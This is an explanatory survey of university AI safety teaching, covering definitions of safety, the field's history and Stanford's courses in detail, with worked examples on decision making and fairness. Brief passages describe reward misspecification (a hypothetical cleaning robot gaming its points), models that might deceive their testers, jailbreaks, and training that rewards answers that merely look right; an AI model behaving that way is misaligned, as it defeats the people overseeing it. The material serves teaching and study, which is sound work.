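# University courses in AI safety: what they teach and what a coherent curriculum would need

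## What counts as a course in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm by accident, through misuse or by pursuing the wrong goals. Universities teach it in departments of computer science, engineering and philosophy, and the courses have less in common than their titles suggest. Students in one course spend a term on the inner workings of language models, while students in another calculate how close a drone can fly to a wall before a crash becomes unavoidable.

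Researchers disagree about the limits of the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers work on biased software as well as work on machines that might escape human control. They concede that many people in the field reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, and that some treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The disagreement matters for teaching because students usually first encounter the field's boundary through a reading list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with and whom the public considers an expert.

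### Three meanings of safety

Engineers of aircraft, cars and robots use "safety" to mean freedom from accidents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) quotes the international standard, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". In practice, engineers keep reducing a risk until it is as low as they can reasonably make it. This only works if somebody has decided what is tolerable. The paper argues that society has not decided this for AI, and that developers have used the gap to promote frameworks that depart from established military standards.

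In courses on ethics and law, safety means protecting people from unfair or unlawful uses of AI. For example, software that ranks neighbourhoods for police patrols can work exactly as its buyer intended and still treat residents unfairly. This meaning of safety has the least settled content. Kuipers (2026), who teaches ethics for AI and robotics at the University of Michigan, warns his students that there is little consensus yet even about the right questions.

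The newest meaning of "safety" concerns large harms from very capable general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) uses the word in this sense. The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the report, which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it sorts those risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) would not count misuse, because it limits safety to unintended harm where nobody is trying to break the system and assigns attackers to the separate field of AI security.

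The University of Southern California (USC) offers *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)*, a professional short course of four and a half days for engineers and managers, priced at $3,500 for the year from July 2026. Item 8 of its outline uses two of these meanings. It distinguishes "AI System Safety", which concerns loss of life or property, illness and environmental damage, from "AI Safety", which concerns the illegal, immoral and unethical. Researchers who worry about advanced AI would find this close to backwards, because large-scale loss of life is their central concern in AI safety. USC's own course description does not keep to the distinction, since it uses "AI safety" in connection with autonomous vehicles, where the obvious harm is a crash.

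The USC instructors also set out to show that AI is "just another tool in a suite of software functionalities", and so to apply existing software-safety methods to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini survey arguments about advanced AI that start from the opposite expectation, that more capable systems will act for longer periods without supervision and may pursue goals at odds with human interests. If so, a hazard analysis written for ordinary software will miss the main hazard.

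Degree courses also differ in what they count as AI safety. Princeton's seminar *AI Safety & Alignment*, which Elad Hazan's page *Teaching* lists under autumn 2023, explicitly excluded fairness because other courses covered it, while Stanford University's introductory course treats fairness as a safety issue. At IIT Kharagpur (2026), an Indian engineering institute, the course description includes accidents, misuse, machine ethics and policy, but none of the seventeen syllabus topics is about policy, and nearly all concern language models.

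### Models, training and alignment

Most of the systems in these courses are models, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. Training sets the parameters by running the model on an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and making a small change to each parameter to lower the loss. One step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. After many steps, the model performs well on the examples. Because people don't program the model rule by rule, they can't simply read off what it will do next.

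A large language model (LLM) learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, roughly a word or part of a word. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. A model trained only this way continues text plausibly but may not answer questions well, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that this method is useful because, on complicated tasks, people can judge an answer more easily than they can write one.

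That advantage disappears once people can no longer judge the answer. Researchers in *scalable oversight* therefore look for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one proposal, called debate, the system defends its answer against a copy of itself, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone decides who won.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers must turn that intention into something a computer can measure. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the danger in a talk abstract for Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018), a seminar on AI safety. He warned that training by reward could become extremely good at raising simple short-term quantities, such as profit or user engagement, without matching progress in working out what people want. Not all teachers define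 alignment the same way. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, a course on AI alignment, explicitly does not adhere to any particular definition, according to its description.

*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. In the standard example, tiny changes to an image, which a person may not notice, cause a model to name the wrong object. Testers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *red-teaming*, they act as ill-intentioned users. *Interpretability* is the set of methods for finding out what happens inside a trained model. Older methods showed which parts of an input most affected the output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to trace the steps by which the model computes its answer, partly because many researchers doubt that behaviour alone could reveal a system that deceives its testers.

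### Credits, seminars, electives and prerequisites

Course pages assume readers know North American academic terms. A credit course counts towards a degree, and its number of credits or units indicates how much. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026), a master's course with lectures and weekly exercises, carries 6 credit points, which in the European system stand for roughly 150 to 180 hours of work. USC's short course carries no degree credit, but participants earn 3.2 continuing education units, a measure for professional training in which one unit normally means ten hours of instruction. Someone who audits a course attends without earning credit, and Stanford University does not record audited courses on transcripts. Reading groups are not part of the credit system. MAIA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) over eight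 weeks and assigns no work between meetings.

A seminar is a class built around discussion of readings or around visiting speakers, rather than lectures. The workload varies widely. Students who took Stanford's CS 521 for credit had to attend six of eight talks, so a credit-bearing course need not have an exam. An elective is a course that students choose from a list, rather than one everyone must take. USC's *System Safety Certificate* requires three courses and offers four electives, including the AI course.

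Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) required students to have completed at least one advanced course in a field such as machine learning or robotics, although the work consisted mostly of reading, writing and discussion. UMass Amherst sets no formal prerequisite for its alignment course but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning, which for most students probably has the same effect as a requirement.

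### Where the courses came from

The oldest strand is safety engineering. Aircraft builders long used what *The History of System Safety* calls the fly-fix-fly approach, in which they flew a machine, repaired what failed and flew it again. This was inadequate for systems that had to be safe the first time. The alternative was *system safety*, in which designers look for hazards before anything operates and remove them from the design. In *Beyond the Classroom with System Safety*, Smith traces this approach to the nuclear missile programme.

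Universities became involved early. USC opened its aviation safety programme on 1 September 1952, after heavy Air Force losses, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. In December 1963, Roger Lockwood of USC founded what became the International System Safety Society. It is less clear when students could first earn a degree in the subject. *U.S.C. Institute of Safety and Systems Management* dates a USC master's programme in aerospace for military personnel in Europe to 1963, but it is a copy of an encyclopedia article and so weak evidence. USC's mid-1990s catalogue, *Courses of Instruction*, lists System Safety as a three-unit course, but the subject was decades old by then. Similar concerns entered robotics through control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. In her 2018 talk at Stanford, Claire Tomlin of Berkeley described computing which states a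 flying robot can reach, so that it can learn to fly better without colliding.

Computing ethics has a clearer first course. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, wrote about automation, unemployment and the duties of engineers from the late 1940s, but he founded no teaching tradition. In 1976 Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, noticed that computers changed the cases he was discussing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, he named a new field "computer ethics" and designed an experimental course, mainly for computer science students. In 1978 he produced a teaching kit with suggested catalogue descriptions and course objectives. *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) adds that Bynum developed his own course in 1979 and that Deborah Johnson's 1985 textbook set the standard for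 university teaching. Bynum also wrote the encyclopedia entry and had attended one of Maner's workshops, so both accounts come from a participant.

Maner held that computers create moral problems that would not otherwise exist, while Johnson thought they give familiar problems about privacy, power and responsibility a new twist. Curriculum committees still have to settle this disagreement, because on Maner's view the subject needs its own course, whereas on Johnson's a good general ethics course could in principle cover it. Courses specifically on AI appear in the record four decades after Maner's course. The University of Edinburgh listed a philosophy course on the ethics of AI in its 2017–18 catalogue, and Joi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain taught MIT's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in spring 2018.

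Alignment research first reached students through reading lists that circulated outside universities. In August 2016 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an *AI safety syllabus* by Jan Leike and others. It listed textbooks on game theory, probability and philosophy, and warned that a student's university might not offer courses in the relevant areas. The earliest dated university course with "AI safety" in its title may be CS595D at UC Santa Barbara, a one-hour weekly seminar that began on 22 September 2016. The department's record gives it two units, so it carried credit.

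The full title of Santa Barbara's seminar paired AI safety with bias in machine learning, and its weekly papers covered fairness, unreliable datasets and model theft. It was not an alignment course in today's sense. The same autumn, the University of Washington's *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016) covered safety, explainability and ethics together. Both groups read a paper on stealing machine-learning models and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that helped set the field's technical agenda.

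In the spring of 2018, a Columbia University course covered all three meanings of AI safety in one term. It opened with four sessions on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, then moved through unemployment, predictive policing, a single session on *Concrete Problems* and another on formal methods for proving software correct. The 2026 courses at Tübingen and Kharagpur are narrower. Both focus on language models, and Tübingen's also covers the agents that developers build from them. This narrowing is what one would expect after a single kind of system came to dominate the field, though two courses are too few to establish a trend.

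### What syllabi and surveys can show

A course page is good evidence of what an instructor intended to teach and thought worth reading, but weaker evidence of what was taught. The last two talks in Stanford's 2018 seminar were cancelled, and a Columbia course that covered concrete safety problems cancelled a class because of snow. Those pages record the changes, but many instructors never update theirs.

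Some pages probably don't describe real courses. UC Merced's *[Sample] RoboEthics* (2024) and UMKC's *[Sample] RoboEthics* (2023), from the University of Missouri–Kansas City, have identical descriptions, which look like filler from a website template. *AI Safety Seminar* (2025) lists a room and office hours but gives the instructor's name as "[Your Name]". A count of AI courses based on a title search would include all three and miss a robotics course that teaches collision avoidance but doesn't have the word "safety" in its title.

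Syllabus studies collect many syllabi and count or code what they contain. The practice dates back to at least 1990. *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)* records a collection from that year of eleven syllabi on computing and social responsibility, two of them specifically on ethics for computer professionals. Such studies can show what instructors commonly include or leave out, which a single syllabus cannot. But they inherit every fault in the syllabi, and the coding adds more. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) compared a small set of courses in a scan they call illustrative. They write that Princeton's seminar includes coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers, but their table lists only readings, presentations and a final talk for the same course and rates its technical practice "Limited".

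End-of-course surveys give more direct evidence about students, though they mostly measure opinion. Tan and colleagues surveyed the 35 students on their own course in Japan and received 19 valid answers. Of those 19 students, 16 (84%) reported that they had at least somewhat achieved the goal in ethics and safety reasoning. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%, depending on the views of the 16 students who gave no valid answer. Students who feel able to reason about safety also may not be able to do it.

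Giving comparable tests at the start and end of a course measures learning more directly. NCSCE's *Computer Ethics* describes a course whose instructors gave a broad test on the first day and another on the same ideas at the end of the semester. Higher scores on the second test would show that students knew more, but without a comparison group they would not show how much of the improvement the course had caused.

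## Stanford: an introductory course and a list of advanced ones

The Stanford Center for AI Safety publishes a list of the university's courses on building safe AI systems. The list divides them into core courses, meant to build a foundation, and six in-depth courses for advanced study. Mykel Kochenderfer teaches the in-depth course on decision making under uncertainty. Two others cover robot autonomy, and another covers safe and interactive robotics. The last two are on advanced feedback control (using measurements of a machine's error to correct its motion as it moves) and state estimation and filtering (working out where a machine is from noisy sensor readings).

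The Center's advanced courses in AI safety are mostly about controlling machines that move. Judging by their titles, none of the six is about language models, which take up nearly all of the 2026 syllabus at Kharagpur. Four professors teach the six courses between them, so the selection may reflect who works with the Center as much as any view of what safety requires.

Four more courses are listed under neither level: AI governance, validation of safety-critical systems, navigation for autonomous systems, and *AI's Psyche and Psych*, taught by Nina Vasan. A second version of the list, on another Stanford site, lacks these four, which suggests that the Center added them later without assigning them a level. Neither version is dated, but the longer one gives the same four teachers for the governance course as that course's September 2025 syllabus, so it is probably no older than 2025.

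### CS221, the general course on AI

The in-depth courses draw on ideas taught in CS221, the computer science department's general course on AI principles and techniques. Percy Liang taught it in autumn 2025, with twenty lectures, eight homeworks, an exam and a project. Stanford's *CS221* (2025) lists the main topics as machine learning, search, Markov decision processes, game playing, Bayesian networks and logic.

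Search means finding the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal when the result of each action is certain, as in planning a route on a map. A *Markov decision process* drops the certainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. The value of a state, if the system acts as well as possible from there on, satisfies

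V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A program that can calculate V chooses its actions by picking, in each state, the one that gives the maximum. Liang spent three lectures on this.

Game playing adds an opponent who chooses whatever reply is worst for the program. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend on which others. A program can use it to calculate, for example, the probability that a sensor has failed given a strange reading. With logic, a program represents facts as statements and derives what must follow from them.

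Safety teaching relies on this material because it lets people state safety problems precisely. An attack on a model can be modelled as a game against an opponent, and an engineer can try to prove that a robot never enters a forbidden state. The equation for V also shows why a badly chosen goal is so serious. The designer's wishes enter the equation only through R, so if R is wrong, a better method of calculating V produces behaviour that fits the wrong goal more closely.

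CS221 is less useful as preparation for work on language models. In 2025 only one lecture title mentioned them, and Liang marked that lecture as new, along with others on AI and society and on AI supply chains. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page on the course's ethics material, says that every assignment gives students an occasion to reflect on ethics or make an ethical choice, on topics including justice, duties to future generations and technologies that people can use to do harm.

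The instructors warn that the course moves fast. They care more that students are comfortable with the background material than that they know particular results (the course never uses eigenvectors, for example).

### CS120 week by week

*Introduction to AI Safety*, or CS120, is open to students with much less preparation. The Stanford (2024) schedule has nineteen meetings between 24 September and 5 December. Max Lamparth, who created the course, planned to teach thirteen and left six to guests. The first lecture was about what "safe AI" means, and the second was an optional recap of machine learning. The course description separates problems within a particular model from systemic ones, which arise from how people and institutions use models.

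**Reward and preferences.** The second week covered how developers tell a system what they want. Students need to understand that a system trained on a reward learns to raise the reward as written. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot earns one point for each unit of dust it picks up. The room contains ten units, and at each step the robot can either pick up one unit or tip out everything it has collected. Over 100 steps, the robot earns 10 points if it cleans the room and then stops, but 91 if it keeps collecting all ten units and tipping them out again, which leaves nine units on the floor at the end.

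The second robot is working properly, and it does better than the first at the task as the designer wrote it. This is *reward misspecification*: the reward does not express what the designer wants, and training exploits the difference. The designer could deduct a point for every unit the robot tips out, which would make the trick worthless. But the robot could still gain points by knocking over a flowerpot, so the designer would have to think of that too.

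Reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids a handwritten reward. In the usual model of people's choices, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The difficulty then moves from the designer to the judges. If judges tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the scores will favour confidence, and more comparisons from the same judges won't correct this.

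A model can learn a pattern that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. If every photograph of a cow in the training set shows grass, and no other photograph does, a model that detects grass will score as well as one that recognises cows. Developers can't distinguish the two until someone tests them on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Training data also affects fairness, which the course description includes. If a group of people supplies 2% of the examples, errors about that group barely affect the average loss, so training does little to reduce them.

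**Adversarial weaknesses.** An attacker leaves the model's parameters θ alone and looks for a small change δ to the input x that raises the loss L(θ, x + δ). Small changes can be enough because an image contains many numbers (150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the most harmful direction changes the total by about 15. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically change the total by about 0.04. This is why a model can cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

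**Interpretability.** Lamparth divided this topic into one lecture on methods that need full access to the model's internals and one on methods that treat the model as a black box. An investigator with full access can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the model's internal numbers, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To find that out, the investigator has to change the internal numbers and see whether the output changes. With a black box, the investigator can only change the input, for instance by deleting a word, and see how the output changes.

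**Decisions, validation and values.** Robert Moss lectured on decisions in safety-critical applications, and Sydney Katz on validation, or testing whether a system meets its safety requirements before and during use. CS120 students got one lecture on each of these subjects, to which Stanford also devotes whole courses. Jared Moore gave a guest lecture on aligning a system with several values at once. He later taught a course on whether AI systems can be moral agents. Its questions, set out in *How to make a moral agent* (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026), include who is to blame when ChatGPT tells a lie.

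**Anthropomorphism and governance.** Two lectures covered the habit of treating AI systems as people and whether an intelligent system wants anything. The habit can mislead a tester in two ways. A model trained on human writing may produce the sentence "I am afraid" whether or not it has anything like fear, and it may steer steadily towards an outcome without producing any text about wanting it. Between them, Anka Reuel spoke on technical AI governance, the study of the tests and tools that make rules about AI enforceable. For example, if a law requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, somebody has to design a test that detects them.

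The course spent most of the term on present systems and ended with a lecture on scalable oversight, subtitled "How to Supervise Advanced AI?" The lecture returned to the human judges discussed in the second week. Once they can no longer spot mistakes, training rewards answers that merely look right.

None of the lecture titles mentions existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), although the course description lists some discussion of future risks. According to the course page, white men in high-income countries wrote much of the recent work on existential risk, so Lamparth and his colleagues chose readings from a wider range of scholars.

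### Grading, and the runs before and after 2024

CS120 students had to attend class and took a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings. The final project counted for a third of the grade, and the quality of two peer reviews for a tenth. The quizzes presumably made up most of the remaining 57%. For the project, students could run experiments, review the literature or write policy recommendations. The course therefore tested whether students could follow research papers but didn't require them to build or test a system.

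CS120 seems to have grown out of STS 10, a three-unit course in Stanford's programme on science, technology and society. SERI's *Courses*, an undated page of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, lists STS 10 as a spring course with the same title and teacher as CS120. STS 10 had weekly quizzes and group discussions, and its description includes many of the same topics, such as interpretability, robustness and governance. Basic knowledge of machine learning was helpful but not required. According to *Max Lamparth*, the teacher's Stanford staff profile, he finished his doctorate in Munich in August 2023, so if STS 10 came before the autumn 2024 run of CS120, it most likely ran in spring 2024.

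The course ran again in autumn 2025, and Stanford posted slides and recordings for most lectures. The peer reviews now counted for a twelfth of the grade, and students had to cite papers from outside the reading list in their projects. Lamparth cut interpretability from two lectures to one. Governance, which had a full guest lecture in 2024, now shared a meeting with model evaluation. New guests included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and two speakers from OpenAI on mental health. Speakers from these companies know current systems well, but they were also teaching students about the safety of their employers' products.

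Another new session, by Martin Castillo-Quintana of the University of Chicago, was on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. The theory reveals another weakness in learning rewards from comparisons. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because r_A would have to be above r_B, r_B above r_C, and r_C above r_A. A reward model trained on the three people's choices will still produce scores, but the disagreement won't be visible in them.

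It is unclear whether CS120 is running in autumn 2026. The course page still carries the 2025 schedule. Stanford's *Course Schedule* for spring 2026 and the one for winter 2027 omit CS120, but neither would be expected to include an autumn course. Lamparth's staff profile describes his postdoctoral post in the past tense but lists him as still teaching CS120. The course could easily lapse because it depends so heavily on one person in a temporary post.

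### The course on governing AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, and Institutions*, one of the four courses the Center has not assigned to a level, has a larger teaching team: law professor Nate Persily; political theorist Rob Reich, who had spent the previous year advising the US AI Safety Institute; and computer scientists Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo. Students can enrol through law, computer science, communication or political science. The course's aims range from explaining how developers train and evaluate AI systems to writing governance proposals that somebody could act on (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

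The twenty sessions begin with a dispute about how much AI will change the world. Students read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, alongside *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread more like earlier inventions. Later sessions cover European, American and other national approaches, the economy, energy and computing hardware, national security, copyright and AI agents. One session covers how companies govern themselves, including the frameworks in which AI developers state what safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable.

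The session on fairness shows how the course connects technical and legal questions. It introduces two definitions of fairness that can conflict. *Demographic parity* requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group. *Equalized odds*, applied to loans, requires lenders to approve the same share of people who would repay in each group, and the same share of people who would not. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 20 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve those 50 and 20, which satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not, so better software can't settle which definition the law should use.

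Students outside the law school complete three assignments, each worth 30% of the grade, and attendance makes up the remaining 10%. The first assignment is a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words, and the second is a policy memo written in groups of up to three. In the third, the technical governance lab, students choose a capability of an AI model, such as deception or persuasion, and identify a risk that matters for policy. They criticise the existing tests for it and design a better one, including the data, the measurements and a plan for how regulators would use it. They can earn bonus credit by running the test on actual models. The older description on SERI's page mentions only attendance, participation and a research paper.

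Law students are instead graded on a research paper of at least 25 pages. They take part in the group memo, which Persily marks as pass or fail, but don't have to do the philosophy paper or the technical lab. They also don't have to attend the last two sessions, which clash with the law school's reading period. The final session deals most directly with existential risk. A law student and a computer science student could therefore finish the same course having practised quite different things.

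The syllabus is a poor guide to what students learned because it assigned so much reading. By its page counts, students had at least 271 pages to read for the session on labour and competition and 218 for the one on fairness. With two sessions a week, probably few students read everything.

### A catalogue with one broad introduction

The Center lists its courses without an order or prerequisites, and only the numerals in *Principles of Robot Autonomy I* and *II* indicate that one course follows another. Persily and colleagues require no earlier course, and Lamparth's optional recap suggests that he didn't expect every student to know machine learning. A student could take the governance course at any point or skip it.

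A student who took only the six in-depth courses could learn a great deal about keeping a robot from colliding with people, but never study how to train a language model on human preferences or what the law requires of developers. A student who combined CS120 with the governance course would cover nearly every topic in the field, but could apparently complete both without writing any code.

The largest gap comes after CS120. Judging by the titles, no in-depth course focuses on interpretability or the oversight of language models. The computer science department does teach relevant material. Stanford's *Course Schedule* (2025) for the autumn includes Koyejo's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, and Tatsunori Hashimoto and Liang offered *Language Modeling from Scratch* in spring 2026, but neither is among the in-depth courses or the four without a level. The department also taught a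 course on the ethics of AI that spring, but students would have to know that it is relevant to safety and choose it themselves.

Timetables can also stop students from combining courses. On the preliminary schedule for autumn 2025, a student could take decision making under uncertainty at nine on Tuesdays and Thursdays, robot autonomy at half past one and CS120 at three. But CS221 and the governance course overlapped by 35 minutes every Monday and Wednesday. The governance course required attendance and counted latecomers as absent. CS221 lectures were recorded, but anyone who wanted to attend both courses in person had to wait until spring to take CS221.

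## Decision making under uncertainty and the validation of safety-critical systems

Two courses on the Stanford list complement each other. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (AA 228/CS 238), Mykel Kochenderfer teaches students to build systems that make good decisions with incomplete information. In *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* (AA 228V/CS 238V), Sydney Katz teaches them to assess whether such a system is safe enough to use. Both courses take examples from air traffic control and self-driving cars. Neither requires machine learning. Both require basic probability and fluent programming, and the second also requires multivariable calculus.

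Stanford's *AA228/CS238 Decision Making under Uncertainty* uses *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), by Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, as both its textbook and its official lecture notes, according to the autumn 2025 course page. The book is free to download, and a course at the University of Colorado also uses it.

### Probability and utility

A program that makes decisions under uncertainty needs a model of its uncertainty. Listing the probability of every combination of variables quickly becomes impossible, since fifty yes-or-no variables have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. A Bayesian network needs fewer probabilities because each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents. If no variable has more than three parents, at most 400 probabilities describe all fifty variables.

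Stanford's *Bayesian Structure Learning* describes the first project, in which students have to find such networks themselves. They get three datasets, with 8, 13 and 50 variables, and look for the network that fits each one best. They measure fit with the Bayesian score, which increases with the probability of the data under a network, averaged over all the values that the network's probabilities could take. This discourages unnecessary arrows. A network with more arrows is compatible with more kinds of data, so it gives less probability to any one dataset unless the extra arrows capture a real pattern. Even 8 variables allow about 784 billion networks, so students have to write a program that searches well without trying them all.

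The arrows in these networks don't have to show causes. In a sample graph for data on the passengers of the *Titanic*, one arrow runs from the number of parents and children a passenger travelled with to the passenger's sex. The arrow may help with prediction, but the number of relatives aboard has no effect on a passenger's sex. A system that acts on the world needs a model of what its actions will cause, and a good score on this project doesn't show that a network provides one.

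The program also needs a measure of how good each outcome is, its *utility*. One way to set utilities is to give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, then ask a person to compare the other outcomes with gambles between those two. If the person is equally happy with a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7. For each action, the program multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the *expected utility*. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

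One of the course's stated themes is that rational behaviour has a principled mathematical framework. The framework rests on rules for consistent preferences, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A person may well accept this rule, but a group voting by majority can break it, as the three voters in CS120's session on social choice would. The theory therefore covers how to act on a utility function, but not how to get one from people who disagree.

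### Deciding one step at a time

Most decisions affect later ones, and CS221 students learn to describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes. They define the value V of a state with the *Bellman equation*, which has V on both sides, so a program can't find V just by evaluating the other side. In *value iteration*, the program starts with a guess, such as V = 0 for every state, uses the right-hand side to compute a better one, and repeats until the values stop changing.

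Suppose a drone is close to its landing pad. Landing is worth 10 points and crashing is worth 0. If the drone flies fast, it lands with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. If it flies slowly, it lands with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The discount γ is 0.9. On the first pass, the value of trying again is still zero, so flying fast is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, flying slowly is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and V is set to 9. On the second pass, flying slowly is worth 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 9.05, so it is now the better choice. Further passes bring V to about 9.09.

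The answer depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.85, flying slowly is worth only 8.70, so the drone should fly fast despite a 10% chance of crashing. A designer may choose γ to make the calculation finish sooner without noticing that this choice also determines how much risk the drone takes.

Students in a related course apply value iteration to a larger problem. In Stanford's *Optimal and Learning-based Control Homework #3* (2026), they use it to guide a drone across a grid and through a storm. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can learn from experience through reinforcement learning, which Kochenderfer also teaches. This process includes crashes, so engineers do as much of it as they can in simulation.

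### Hidden states and the value of information

The drone in this example always knows where it is. A car approaching a crossing doesn't know whether the person on the kerb is about to step out. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds this kind of ignorance. The true state s is hidden, and after each action a the system receives an observation o, which has probability O(o | a, s′) if the new state is s′. The system keeps a *belief* b, the probabilities it gives to the possible states, and updates it by

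b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o),

where the sum runs over the possible old states. The sum predicts where the world has probably moved. Multiplying by O then favours the states that fit the observation, and dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of the pedestrians waiting at a crossing step out. A sensor reports "crossing" with probability 0.8 if the pedestrian is about to cross and 0.1 if not. Stopping carries a penalty of 1, and driving on carries a penalty of 10 if the pedestrian crosses and 0 otherwise. Without the sensor, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the car should always stop, with a penalty of 1.

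The sensor reports "crossing" with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The pedestrian is about to cross in 0.16 of that 0.24, so the belief that the pedestrian is about to cross rises to 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67. The sensor gives the other report with probability 0.76, and the belief then falls to 0.04 / 0.76 = 0.05.

| Sensor's report | Probability of the report | Belief that the pedestrian will cross | Cost of stopping | Expected cost of driving on |
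|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossing" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 | 6.67 |
| "Not crossing" | 0.76 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.53 |

The car should stop after the first report and drive on after the second, which gives an expected loss of 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.53 = 0.64. The sensor reduces the expected loss by 0.36 per encounter. This reduction is its *value of information*, and a designer should use the sensor only if doing so adds no more than 0.36 in other losses per encounter.

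Information has value only if it can change a decision. The car should drive on only when its belief is below 0.1, the point at which stopping and driving on have equal expected costs. A sensor that detected 60% of crossing pedestrians, with the same rate of false alarms, would never bring the belief below 0.1. The car would stop whichever report it received, so the sensor's information would be worthless.

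The result also depends on the cost of 10. In 4% of all encounters, the pedestrian crosses and the car drives on, a rate nobody would accept on a real road. The calculation is correct for a designer who would rather take a 9% chance of driving at a crossing pedestrian than stop for certain. If the cost were above 19, the car should stop whatever the sensor reports.

A better-designed car would take more readings before driving on. If the errors of separate readings are independent, a second "not crossing" report lowers the estimated probability of a crossing to 0.012. With a penalty of one million, the car would need nine such reports in a row before driving on. But if low sun blinds the sensor, all nine readings can be wrong for the same reason, and the car will assign a near-zero probability to a crossing that is happening. Students therefore have to check whether errors are independent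 as well as how common they are.

Deciding when to look again is the central problem in a POMDP. The Bellman equation still applies, with the belief in place of the state:

V(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)].

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible observations. Looking again may bring no immediate reward but still be the best action, because it leads to beliefs from which the car can choose better. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems because the number of beliefs grows so large. With 100 possible states, there are about 43 trillion beliefs even if probabilities are limited to steps of one tenth. Engineers therefore use approximations. Another of the course's stated themes is that success depends on how a person represents and approximates the problem.

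### How students on the decision course earn their grades

Three quizzes count for 45% of the grade, two programming projects for 20% and a final project for 35%. For the final project, students find an application of the theory, formulate it mathematically and solve it. They also review another student's work. Students don't have to attend in person, even for exams.

In the first project, students compete for the highest Bayesian score, but any method that beats a baseline should earn full marks for the networks. According to Stanford, a correctly implemented algorithm should beat it easily. Students must write their own scoring function and may not use packages for learning network structure. They may ask AI tools for advice but must write all the code themselves. The written explanation is worth 40% of the project, which gives some protection against students submitting code they don't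 understand.

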